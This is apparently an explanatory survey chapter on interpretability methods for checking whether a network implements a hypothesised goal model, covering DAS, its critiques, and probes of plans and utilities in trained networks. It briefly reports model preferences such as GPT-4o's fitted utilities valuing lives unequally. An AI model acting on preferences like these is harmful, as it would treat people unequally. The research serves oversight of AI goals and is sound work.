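### A variable spread over two neurons

Suppose an assistant judges an action by its gains x and y for two people and its harm z to a third. The goal model adds the gains, S = x + y, and then computes Value = 2S − z. The network has two hidden neurons:

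h₁ = S + z
h₂ = S − z
output = h₁/2 + 3·h₂/2

The output equals 2S − z, so the network and the goal model agree on every input, but neither neuron holds S by itself.

Take the base (1, 0, 1) and the source (2, 1, 0), so that S is 1 on the base and 3 on the source. With S from the source and the harm from the base, the goal model predicts 2 × 3 − 1 = 5. The network gives these results:

| What the researcher swaps | Hidden neurons | Output |
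|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (2, 0) | 1 |
| h₁ | (3, 0) | 1.5 |
| h₂ | (2, 3) | 5.5 |
| Both neurons | (3, 3) | 6 |

None of them is 5. The 1.5 from swapping h₁ alone doesn't match any swap in the goal model, where swapping S gives 5, swapping z gives 2 and swapping both gives 6.

The solution is to rotate the axes by 45° before swapping. The new coordinates are

r₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 = √2·S
r₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2 = −√2·z

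so r₁ depends only on S and r₂ only on z. The base has the coordinates (1.41, −1.41) and the source has (4.24, 0). Replacing only r₁ gives (4.24, −1.41), and rotating back gives h = (4, 2). The output is now 2 + 3 = 5, as the goal model predicts.

If each gain and the harm can be 0 or 1, there are eight inputs and 64 combinations of base and source over which to compute the IIA. Swapping r₁ gives the right output for all 64. Swapping h₁ gives it for only 12, or 19%, and in all 12 the base and source have the same S and the same z, so the swap changes nothing.

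Swapping both neurons gives the right output whenever the base and source have the same harm value, which is half the combinations. A researcher who tested only such pairs would get an IIA of 100% and wrongly conclude that the whole layer stands for S. The tests therefore need to include pairs that differ in the other variables too.

### Learning the rotation

We could work out this rotation because we knew the formulas for the neurons. In a trained network, researchers have to search for it. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns the rotation by gradient descent. The swap can be written as

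h′ = h_base + Rᵀ(R·h_source − R·h_base)

The rows of R are the directions that are supposed to hold the variable. They have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. R·h measures the activations along these directions, so the formula replaces that part of the base's activations and leaves the rest unchanged. For S in the example, R is the single row (0.71, 0.71). The term in brackets is 2.83. Multiplying it by Rᵀ gives (2, 2), and adding this to the base changes it from (2, 0) to (4, 2).

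The loss measures how far the network's output after a swap is from the high-level model's prediction. Gradient descent changes only R and leaves the network's weights frozen.

In the two-neuron network, a single angle determines R. At 0°, the search swaps h₁ alone and gets 1.5 instead of 5. Turning the direction towards h₂ raises the output, so gradient descent increases the angle. But for this pair of inputs, both 45° and about 98° give an output of 5. A second pair distinguishes them. With the same base, (1, 0, 1), and the source (1, 0, 0), S is the same on both inputs, so the swap should leave the output at 1. At 45° it does, but at 98° the output becomes 2.6. Pairs on which a swap should leave the output unchanged are therefore as useful as pairs on which it should change the output.

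The first experiment with DAS used the four-shape task from the earlier example and the same high-level model, which makes one comparison for each pair. This time the weights were trained instead of set by hand. The network had three hidden layers, took each object as a random vector, and was perfectly accurate on objects that were not in its training data.

In the first hidden layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 100%. The best alignment from a direct search over groups of neurons reached 60%, and the assignment of neurons closest to the learned rotation reached 73%. Geiger and colleagues also tested a high-level model that stores the identity of the first object and does all the comparing in the last step. That model also solves the task, but its IIA never exceeded 55%, so the swaps distinguished two algorithms that give the same answers.

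The layer also mattered. The IIA for the two-comparison model was at most 67% in the second layer and at most 53% in the third. The network may have already combined the two comparisons by then.

Even a perfect score may not show what a variable consists of. In another experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs in a single word, such as "taxi" and "car". DAS found a subspace that behaved exactly like the variable "the first word entails the second". But a further rotation split this subspace into one part for each word, with an IIA of 97 to 98%. The network had stored the two words separately rather than the relation between them. The same test on the equality network scored 51%, about chance, so that network did store the relation. A subspace that behaves like "honesty matters more here" could similarly hold separate assessments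 of honesty and flattery, which training might change independently.

### Choosing the size and the place

With DAS, the researcher still has to choose the layer, the position in the text and the number of directions. For a layer of 1,024 neurons, just trying every number of directions would take 1,024 runs. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, replaced this search with *Boundless DAS*, which learns the number of directions along with the rotation. Each rotated coordinate gets a swap weight between 0 and 1, close to 1 inside a boundary and close to 0 outside it. Gradient descent moves the boundary while the transition gradually sharpens, until each coordinate is either swapped completely or left alone.

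Wu and colleagues tested the method on Alpaca, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it whether a price lay between two limits, and it answered correctly 85% of the time. They then compared four high-level models that would all solve the task. A model that checks the price against each limit separately reached an IIA of 86%, and one with a variable only for the lower limit reached 90%. A model that uses the midpoint between the limits reached 70%, and one that treats the two limits as a single variable reached 72%.

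In successful searches, each variable took up only 5 to 10% of the available dimensions. A rotation that Wu and colleagues learned with the price limits $5.49 and $8.49 also worked for $2.51 and $5.51, so it was not merely fitted to the first pair.

Researchers still use this method. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026), for example, uses Boundless DAS to study how language models choose pronouns. But choosing where to intervene can still require a large search. *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) trains a separate DAS intervention for every layer and every position in its sentence templates.

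One way to avoid this is to train a second network to choose the position. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives this network a description of the variable, such as "the country of a city", and the language model's activations on both prompts. For the base "Vienna is in" and the source "I love Paris", the network selects the last piece of "Vienna" and the word "Paris". Swapping a learned subspace between them makes the language model answer "France". The researcher still chooses the layer.

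A search this flexible can find shortcuts. The second network could have learned to check whether the base prompt asked about the described attribute and make an effective swap only if it did. That shortcut would have produced the right outputs without locating the variable, so Sun and colleagues hid that part of the prompt from the second network.

They also found that the best place to copy from can differ from the best place to paste. For city names of three tokens (the pieces a model divides text into), the second network usually copied from the last token of the source's city and pasted into the second-to-last token of the base's. A version that had to treat both prompts alike used the last token for both. This restricted version is better for a state map, which needs one place to read the variable from.

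*PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) chooses the layer by comparing effects. It records how swapping each high-level variable changes the high-level model's output, and how swapping each candidate part of the network changes the network's output. It then matches variables to parts with similar effects using *optimal transport*, which pairs up two collections so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. In the first pair from the gains-and-harm example, swapping S raises the output by 4, while swapping h₁ raises it by 0.5 and swapping h₂ by 4.5. On this evidence, h₂ would be the better match for S, though an exact match would still require a rotation.

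The matching can also narrow DAS's search. On a multiple-choice task with the language model Gemma-2-2B, DAS took 510 minutes to search all 26 layers. Searching only the layers the matching selected took 25 minutes, and the average IIA fell from 89.6% to 87.5%.

### Listing answers instead of writing an algorithm

All of these methods need a high-level model that can compute the right answer after every swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* points out that IIA depends only on this answer, not on how the high-level model produced it. The researcher can therefore replace the model with a much shorter *semantic program*, which lists one possible answer for each value of the variable and gives a rule for how a swap should change the answer.

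Suppose a prompt asks what colour coconuts are and gives four options labelled X, C, P and A, with "brown" second. The variable is the position of the correct option, so the list is X, C, P, A. The method measures how the language model divides its probability among these labels. If the model gives 70% to C and 5% to each of the others, rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1 gives (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06).

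The source is another question, with labels K, B, Q and D, on which the language model favours the fourth option. Under the rule, the swap should give each option in the base the probability of the option in the same position in the source, so the model should then favour A, the base's fourth option. Gradient descent searches for a subspace in which the swap has this effect, while the language model stays frozen, as in DAS.

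The researcher no longer has to supply a runnable high-level model, carefully chosen pairs of prompts, or the correct answer after each swap. The method pairs prompts at random and takes its targets from the language model. The main experiments used correct answers to exclude prompts that the language model got wrong, but removing this filter lowered IIA by less than one point in a test with Gemma-2-2B.

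With the same amount of data and training, the method performed about as well as DAS. Its advantage showed when the language model was wrong. In a test on science questions, Gemma-2-2B had answered some of the source questions incorrectly. After the swap, the model gave its own source answer to the base question 86% of the time, compared with 72% when the search had used correct answers as its targets. The swap is supposed to carry over what the model concluded, even if that differs from the correct answer. Someone studying an assistant's goals likewise needs to find the goals it has, even if they differ from the ones it should have.

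The same list of answers can also be used to request a value without a source prompt. A small additional component learns to change the subspace so that the language model gives the requested answer. This worked for 94.8% of new requests on the multiple-choice task but for only about 64% on an addition task, where chance was 50%.

Some variables are harder to specify this way. For the carry in 47 + 28, the list is 75 and 65, the sums with and without the carry, so writing it requires solving the problem first. For the assistant's goals, a developer could list the true reply and the pleasing reply, but a rule that only transfers the source's answer would probably locate the final choice instead of the priorities behind it. The developer would have to write the rule so that priorities affect the answer only when truth and approval conflict.

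### From a state map to a model map

A successful search finds a place in the network and a way to intervene on it, but as Chang and colleagues point out, this isn't yet a map from activations to values. In the gains-and-harm network, the researcher can swap r₁ correctly without knowing that it equals √2·S. To get the state map τ, they also have to run inputs with known gains and see which value of r₁ goes with which S.

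The state map still leaves out the goals. The numbers 2 and −1 in Value = 2S − z are the same on every input, so swaps between inputs cannot change them. But the researcher can work them out from the effects of swaps. Raising S from 1 to 3 raises the output from 1 to 5, or 2 per unit of gain. Lowering z from 1 to 0 raises the output from 1 to 2, so each unit of harm lowers the output by 1. The model map A therefore has to include the search, the reading of values and the measurement of these effects.

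Like any state map, this one can go out of date. Suppose further training changed the two hidden neurons to √2·S and √2·z and adjusted the output weights so that the output was still 2S − z. The assistant's goals would be the same, but swapping along the old 45° direction would give 1.5 instead of 5. A new search would find S in the first neuron.

To apply the model map throughout training, the developer therefore has to repeat the search at each *checkpoint*, a saved version of the weights. At the speeds Chang and colleagues measured, searching ten checkpoints of Gemma-2-2B would take about 85 hours with the full search and 4 with the guided one. Each new search also risks error. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) argues that the training objective of DAS can inflate the effects measured with it. The next section covers such doubts.

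*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) repeated the search on two checkpoints of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, an open model with weights released after each stage of post-training. One checkpoint came after supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example replies, and the other after all the later stages. The variable was the carry in four-digit addition, and Dalton chose problems where swapping it should change exactly one digit of the answer. For each checkpoint, Dalton trained Boundless DAS on 1,024 pairs and tested it on 64 others. Swapping the learned subspace produced the predicted answer in one of the 64 cases for the earlier checkpoint and eight for the final one, even though the subspaces took up about half of all the dimensions.

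The increase from 1.6% to 12.5% doesn't show that later training gave the model a carry variable, because neither map works well enough to compare. Probe results alone would have been more reassuring. At the end of the prompt, probes predicted the carry into a column correctly 71% of the time for the earlier checkpoint and 74% for the final one, compared with 57% for always guessing the more common value. Both checkpoints' activations contained information about the carry, but changing them along the probe's direction didn't change the answer as predicted either.

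Dalton notes that the carry might be spread over more of the network or stored in a way that no rotation can isolate. Dalton also notes that the search may have been done in the wrong place, or that the network may not use a carry the way the high-level model does. Wu and colleagues give a similar warning about failed searches in general.

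## How exact and how unique the maps are

Dalton's search for a carry failed, while other searches found the position of a multiple-choice answer fairly easily. Such results are hard to compare when every study uses its own models, prompts and scoring, so Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) built *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which covers four tasks and five models.

One part of the benchmark tests how well a method can find a given variable. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) describes how contestants submit a *featurizer* (a function that rewrites activations as a list of features), its inverse, and the positions of the features that should hold the variable. In DAS, the featurizer is the learned rotation. The score is based on the IIA of swapping the selected features.

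DAS did best, and features from sparse autoencoders did no better than plain neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct activations from many features, only a few of which are active at a time. It is trained without any information about the variable that researchers will later look for.

But in two-digit addition, where the variable is the carry, scores stayed near chance. Either the models add without computing a carry or the methods can't find it. None of the tasks involves goals or preferences, so the benchmark tests these methods only on simpler variables.

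### One network, several high-level models

An IIA of 70% can result from failures spread evenly across inputs or confined to certain ones. In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) found that several high-level models, each covering some of the inputs, can describe a network better than any single one.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10, which it learned to do perfectly. They used DAS to look for different quantities in each layer. Up to layer 4, they could swap each of the three numbers separately, so the network hadn't added anything yet. By layer 11, only the total was left. In between, the sum of the first two numbers fit better than the other partial sums, but no partial sum or single number fit completely. The total fit every layer, but a high-level model containing only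 the total doesn't show how the network adds.

Pîslar and colleagues therefore let the high-level model depend on the input. A combined model might, for example, start with the first two numbers when X is at most 3 and with the last two when X is larger. It uses the trivial model, which has only the total, for inputs that neither of the other two models explains. The *strength* of the combined model is the share of inputs for which it doesn't use the trivial model.

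To choose the groups, they test every pair of inputs in both directions under each high-level model. They collect as many inputs as they can for one model while keeping the IIA within that group above a chosen level. Then they set those inputs aside and repeat with the rest.

In a second task, the network evaluated logical expressions, with 64 possible inputs. When the IIA had to be 100%, single models covered at most half of the inputs, while one combination of models covered 75% and another 88%. When the IIA only had to be 80%, the same single models covered all the inputs. An IIA therefore means little unless the researcher also reports the coverage.

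This procedure picks inputs because their swaps succeeded, so there may be no rule for deciding which group a new input belongs to. A developer would find a goal model useful if it held for medical questions, but not if it held for 60% of prompts and there was no way to recognise them in advance.

Training can also change how many prompts a goal model covers. Suppose the goal model covers 90% of prompts before an update and the upgraded goal model covers 60% afterwards. The two routes may agree on the prompts that both models cover, but the developer still can't describe what happened on the rest.

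### A map that can fit anything

A low score may mean only that no rotation can isolate the variable, as Dalton noted about the carry. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require rotations, so a researcher could try a more flexible map.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that complete flexibility makes the test worthless. If the map can be any invertible function of each layer's activations, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that solves the task. This holds for interchange interventions. The theorem has five assumptions:

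- One can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, as one can with texts.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that lead to it.
- The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order.
- The network solves the task, so it agrees with the algorithm when nobody intervenes.

Sutter and colleagues consider these assumptions reasonable for language models, though they note that the second and third can fail.

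The theorem is less surprising if we think of the map as a lookup table. Suppose the high-level model has one variable, V. The map could rewrite the activations as two parts, one for the value of V and one that identifies the input. After a swap, the first part comes from the source and the second from the base. If the two inputs have different values of V, the network never produces this combination on its own, so nothing determines which activations it should stand for, and the map can translate it into ones that make the network give the answer the high-level model predicts. The swap then succeeds even if the network computes nothing like V.

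A proof that such a map exists doesn't mean anyone can find it, so Sutter and colleagues trained reversible neural networks to serve as maps. They started with the four-object equality task from the previous section. With rotations, the fit again became much worse in the third layer. The reversible networks fit almost perfectly in all three layers, so the fit no longer seemed to show where the network under study makes its comparisons.

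They then tried an untrained network with random weights. The most flexible map reached an IIA of over 80%, where guessing gives about 50%. However, IIA for the algorithm that stores the first object's identity stayed near 50% with every map. Further experiments suggested that the trained map was too small for that algorithm.

In one language task, the model has to work out who receives something. After "Ana and Ben found a key. Ben gave it to", the right continuation is "Ana". The algorithm has one variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested it on Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The two smallest never learn the task. With a flexible map, the algorithm reached an IIA of 100% on untrained models of every size. Untrained models can't do the task, so they can't be using the algorithm to solve it.

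The largest model began to learn the task at about training step 3,000. The most flexible map gave a nearly perfect fit at every step, including the first. With rotations, the fit improved roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only at the end of training. A developer who used the flexible map would conclude that the network had the same algorithm throughout training.

### Restricting the map

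One reply is to allow only rotations. Geiger and colleagues pointed out in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) that nobody knew of a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. Researchers have found variables stored non-linearly in small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The lack of known examples in large language models is limited support for using only rotations, because researchers who mostly search with rotations will miss variables that require a different kind of map.

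In Sutter and colleagues' experiments, the IIA was sometimes higher than the network's own accuracy even when the map was just a rotation, which suggests that the search for the rotation had partly learned the task.

Another reply is to test the map on new inputs. When Sutter and colleagues trained a flexible map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with different names, the IIA was low, as one would expect if the map were a lookup table. But in the main experiments their flexible maps worked on new sentences, so the test inputs have to differ from the training inputs in ways that matter. For an assistant, new wordings of the same questions may not be enough.

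Contestants in the BlackboxNLP shared task, which used MIB, submitted two non-linear versions of DAS. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* cautions that non-linear featurizers are highly expressive, so a high score may reflect the featurizer more than the language model. One of the entries used a simpler function to limit this expressiveness.

*From Directions to Regions* (2026) instead divides the space of activations into regions, each with its own directions, before anyone specifies a variable. Only the choice among these components depends on the variable, so the researcher has less freedom to tailor the map. On MIB's multiple-choice task and a task about attributes of things such as cities, this method consistently beat other unsupervised methods of learning features and often came close to supervised ones.

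These restrictions can still leave more than one map. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the alignment isn't unique even when the network and the high-level model are fixed. For example, if one layer computes a variable and the next layer passes it on unchanged, a researcher could align the variable with either layer. The choice matters only if training later changes just one of the layers.

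### A valid abstraction that misdescribes the network

A high-level model can be wrong about a network even if the map is simple and every test succeeds. *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with two inputs, X₁ and X₂. The network copies X₁ to a middle neuron and then to the output. X₂ has no effect on the output.

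Suppose a researcher considers only the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 1). The high-level model is a chain, Y₁ → Y₂ → Y₃, in which each variable copies the one before. The researcher aligns Y₁ with X₂, Y₂ with the middle neuron and Y₃ with the output. All the values match on both inputs, and overwriting the middle neuron has the same effect as setting Y₂. The abstraction is formally valid, but it has X₂ as the cause of the output instead of X₁. On the input (1, 0), it predicts 0, while the network outputs 1.

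A commenter suggested adding the explicit condition that X₁ = X₂ to the explanation. The post's author agreed that the predictions would then be correct, but not that the explanation would be a good account of the mechanism. He or she argued that people study mechanisms partly to predict what a network will do on new inputs, and that an explanation with the wrong cause can't be trusted for that.

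The assistant in the first section could present the same problem, because the true reply in Ma and colleagues' training pairs always repeated the assistant's earlier answer. A goal model with a Truth variable could pass every swap between such prompts even if the network only represented whether a reply repeated that answer. To distinguish truth from repetition, a researcher needs prompts where the earlier answer was wrong.

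### Testing the parts that an explanation ignores

Changing X₁ alone would have exposed the mistake in the puzzle. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues, 2026) includes this kind of check in a general measure of error.

Méloux and colleagues assembled ten systems with well-established high-level explanations. One pairs simulated gas particles with the ideal gas law, and another pairs individual predators and prey with the standard equations for their populations. The systems also include an early microprocessor and a transformer whose weights a compiler generated from a known program. For each system, the researchers constructed false explanations and tested whether more than thirty metrics could distinguish the true explanations from the false ones.

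Metrics that compare only outputs, responses to inputs or stored information couldn't do this reliably. Causal metrics did best, but even some of these missed errors in six small test cases. Only the *Causal Abstraction Error* (CAE) detected all six. With H for the high-level model and L for the low-level one, it is

CAE = average of D(Solve(H_ν), τ(Solve(L_μ)))

The experimenter draws a random high-level intervention ν and then a random low-level intervention μ that carries it out. D measures the distance between the two results. In some runs, the experimenter also adds noise to the low-level variables that the map ignores. If the explanation is right, this noise doesn't change the high-level values, so any change counts as error. In another version, the experimenter draws μ first and translates it into ν. A valid abstraction has a CAE of 0.

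In one of the six cases, the explanation X → M → Y ignores two variables, a and b. In the false version, a hidden path turns Y on when exactly one of a and b is on. Both stay off in normal operation, so the explanation works perfectly until someone disturbs one of them. IIA missed this error, and so did CAE without the added noise.

Another case shows why a perfect IIA doesn't certify an abstraction. The system computes m = 2x and then z = m + 3. The explanation claims that m = 3x and z = ⅔m + 3. Both give z = 2x + 3. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, the swaps give these results:

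| | m before the swap | m after the swap | z after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System | 2 | 8 | 11 |
| Explanation | 3 | 12 | 11 |

The outputs agree for every base and source, so the IIA is 100%. But neither the swap nor the comparison of final outputs checks whether m has the value the explanation predicts. CAE can check this by setting m to 6 in both models. The system then outputs 9, while the explanation predicts 7.

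The weights in a goal model depend on the units of its variables, so the explanation's weights can be wrong even if it differs from the system only in the units it uses for m. The explanation gives m a weight of ⅔, while its weight in the system is 1. A developer can't determine from a perfect IIA alone whether training raised the importance of truth from 1 to 2, because the map also has to fix what one unit of truth is.

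IIA detected two of the six errors, and CAE without the noise detected four. But the evidence for adding noise comes mainly from these small examples, because only two of the ten larger systems had any ignored variables. This test would also be harder to apply to a language model, where most activations lie outside any goal model but matter for grammar and facts. Noise in them could garble a reply even if the goal model were right.

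In most systems, about 30 random interventions were enough to detect a false explanation, but finding rare exceptions to an explanation takes more. If an assistant departs from its goal model on one prompt in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 random tests for a 95% chance of seeing it happen at least once. CAE also takes the map as given, so, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't rule out a map that someone has made complicated enough to pass.

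### Choosing the map before the update

This flexibility can make commutation trivial. If the developer can choose a new, unrestricted map after training, then under the theorem's assumptions the upgraded goal model fits the trained network as long as the two give the same answers on ordinary prompts. The condition A(T(θ)) = U(A(θ)) would hold whether the network now ranked truth first, held on to its earlier answers or had memorised the right reply to each prompt. The developer would learn no more from it than from comparing answers, and could predict no better what the assistant will do in a new kind of situation.

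The developer therefore has to fix the map, or the rules for finding it, before training. For a repeated search, the rules should specify the type of map, the layers and subspace sizes to try, the prompts, and the accuracy and coverage that count as a success. This matters even for rotations, because a developer who keeps trying layers until one agrees with the upgraded goal model is more likely to find one that agrees by chance.

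The developer can also run the same search for the upgraded goal model in the network as it was before training and in a copy with random weights. If the goal model fits either about as well as it fits the trained network, the fit is not evidence that training produced the new goals. Sutter and colleagues note that causal abstraction methods have sometimes scored above chance on random networks, so a developer should make this comparison even when using only rotations.

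## Goal variables found inside trained networks

The searches described so far looked for variables such as the relation between two shapes, a price limit or the position of an answer. A goal model needs others, such as a target, a plan or the value of an option. Researchers have found candidates for several of these, but the evidence comes in three strengths:

- A probe can read the variable from the activations. The network may still not use it.
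- Editing the activations changes behaviour in the expected direction. The network then uses something at that place, though the edit may change other things too.
- A complete high-level model predicts the effects of interchange interventions, which is the test for causal abstraction that Mueller and colleagues apply.

### A maze network with two goals

*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer et al., 2023) studied a network that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the 5 × 5 area at the top right. In new mazes, where the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes towards the top-right corner.

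The choice was partly predictable. In about 5,000 mazes where the two routes split, always guessing "cheese" was right 71.4% of the time. A statistical model using three distances, such as the distance from the fork to the cheese, was right 82.4% of the time.

About halfway through, the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of activations laid out like the maze. Mini and colleagues found by eye that 11 of them tracked the cheese. In 200 mazes, they replaced the activations of these 11 channels with those from another maze. The most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

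These swaps are interchange interventions, but the 40% is not an interchange intervention accuracy. Moving the cheese doesn't always change which way to turn, and the network sometimes ignores the cheese, so a correct goal model would also predict no change in many mazes. To measure the accuracy, one would have to compare the result of each swap with the goal model's prediction for that swap.

Mini and colleagues also edited the channels by hand. Raising just one of 32,768 activations often sent the network to the matching part of the maze. They measured success as the average per-step probability of walking straight to the chosen square. In 13 × 13 mazes, the score was 0.647 for editing one channel and 0.695 for editing all 11. Moving the cheese itself worked better, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

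All these edits change where the network locates the cheese. They don't change the mechanism that chooses between the cheese and the corner, which a preference upgrade would change. Mini and colleagues came closer to changing that mechanism by subtracting the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese in the maze. The network then headed for the cheese less often, but it often behaved as it would have in the same maze without cheese. If the difference represented the importance of cheese, adding it should have made the network head there more often, but it did not.

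### Plans in Sokoban networks

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that learned the game by trial and error, without a built-in model of its rules. The network has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

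Researchers trained probes to predict, for every square, whether and from which direction the agent would next enter it, and whether and in which direction the agent would next push a box off it. The probes did far better with the network's activations than with the board itself, and their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

To test whether the network uses these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short and a long route. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and a direction of travel to the start of the long one. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. The table gives the success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with random directions of similar size for comparison:

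| Layer edited | Agent's route | Random edit | Box's route | Random edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random edits often worked too, so some successes may come just from disturbing the short route. But the gap in success rates is large, especially in the last layer. Bush and colleagues also trained new probes on checkpoints from early training. These probes could first read the plans at about the time the agent began to solve more levels when given extra computation time.

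In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) examined a separately trained network of the same design and found they could read its plans without probes. Of its 96 channels, 59 directly hold future moves. Erasing the state these channels carried over from the previous step lowered the solve rate by 57.6%, while doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

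Editing the channels also worked better than editing based on probes. Changing the box channels produced a chosen alternative move 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for probe-based edits. For the agent's own route, the rates were 53.2% and 20.7%. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan. A probe can therefore read a variable accurately but be a poor guide to where the network stores it. The same caution applies to *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), which used Bush and colleagues' probes to compare newer Sokoban networks and found that a two-layer network started with less complete plans than a four-layer one but caught up within a few moves.

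Training subtracted 0.1 points per step, so a natural goal model of the agent would include a Value variable that falls as a route gets longer. Taufeeque and colleagues found no activation that matched this variable. The network's preference for short routes comes from its weights, which extend every route a few squares at a time from both ends. The shorter route usually connects first and then suppresses the others. The researchers used this knowledge to make the agent take the longer of two routes.

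A researcher who only swapped activations could find this network's plans but not its preference, because the preference is part of a mechanism. Taufeeque and colleagues changed that mechanism directly. They multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, and the network, which had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, then solved a 40 × 40 level. This is closer to a training update than any edit to activations, since it changes the weights and has an effect that the high-level description predicted. However, the result covers only one level, and 21 of the 96 channels remain unexplained.

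The evidence about plans is weaker for language models that act as agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes to decode a rough map, the goal's location, and multi-step plans from a model navigating a grid. The model's actions were broadly consistent with the decoded information.

### Utility functions fitted to choices

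Most work on the preferences of language models starts from their answers. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They repeated each question with the options in both orders, then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ² so that the formula

P(x chosen over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

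matched the choices as closely as possible. Φ turns a difference into a probability. If two outcomes have average utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5, for example, the model should choose the first 84% of the time.

The fit improved with model size. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. The utilities fitted to GPT-4o implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that value systems have emerged in language models.

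But a utility function can fit a model's choices without being anywhere in the network. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) shows that the usual way of sampling a model's answer is mathematically the same as adding random noise to a set of utilities and picking the highest. So every language model has a utility function for any single list of options. Saying that a model has one is informative only if the same utilities work for other lists and other wordings, and the paper found that the models' preferences changed with how the options were presented. Averaging over both orders of a pair of options, as Mazeika and colleagues did, can hide part of this problem, because a model that always picked the first option would appear indifferent between everything.

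*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raised a similar doubt about surveys of models' cultural values, whose results may reflect the survey's design. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models' numerical judgments fit together. A model that estimates someone would pay $10 for one item and $4 for another should also estimate that the person would need $6 to accept the second item in place of the first. The paper concluded that no single utility function can faithfully summarise the models' answers. The models were judging what a person would want, so this is only indirect evidence about the models' own preferences.

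Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether fitted utilities predict anything besides choices. The utilities they fitted for seven models predicted new pairwise choices with 94.4% accuracy. They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition, and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its entry won. Other language models compared the entries without seeing the offers.

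Entries that models wrote for an outcome they ranked high beat entries for one they ranked low 51.2% of the time, about chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable effect. The models could have done better, because entries written after a direct instruction to make an effort won 76.8% of comparisons. The offers did have some effect, since entries written for a plainly harmful outcome won only 40.5% of the time against entries with no outcome attached.

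A utility function might guide choices without affecting effort. Mazeika and colleagues found that the largest models gave their highest-utility answer to over 60% of open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, but answering these questions still means making a choice. A goal model based on these utilities would have predicted the choices in Zhou and Ackerman's experiment but not the quality of the work.

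### Values inside language models

A network *implements* a utility function if it holds a value for each option and its choices depend on those values in the way the function specifies. A lookup table with an answer for every pair of options could produce the same choices without holding any values. If an experimenter slightly raises one option's value in the network, that option should start to beat those that used to beat it narrowly and still lose to those that beat it by more. To get the same effect in the lookup table, the experimenter would have to change each affected answer separately.

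Mazeika and colleagues trained probes to predict the fitted utilities from activations, and in larger models their predictions were nearly as accurate as the utilities themselves. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) also edited the utilities. They fitted utilities to two models' choices among tasks from a pool of 6,000, then trained a probe to predict them. On new tasks, the correlation between prediction and utility was 0.87 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 for Qwen-3.5-122B.

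The probe gives a direction in the activations. In Gemma, Gilg and colleagues added this direction to the activations at the words describing one task and subtracted it at the words describing the other. The model chose the first task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on the sign. A random direction had no effect. The direction also tracked changes in preference. Harmful tasks normally scored lower on it than benign ones, but they scored higher when a prompt gave the model an evil persona.

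Three further results make it hard to call this direction the model's utility function:

- In Qwen, where the probe was more accurate, the same kind of edit barely changed the choices. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks.
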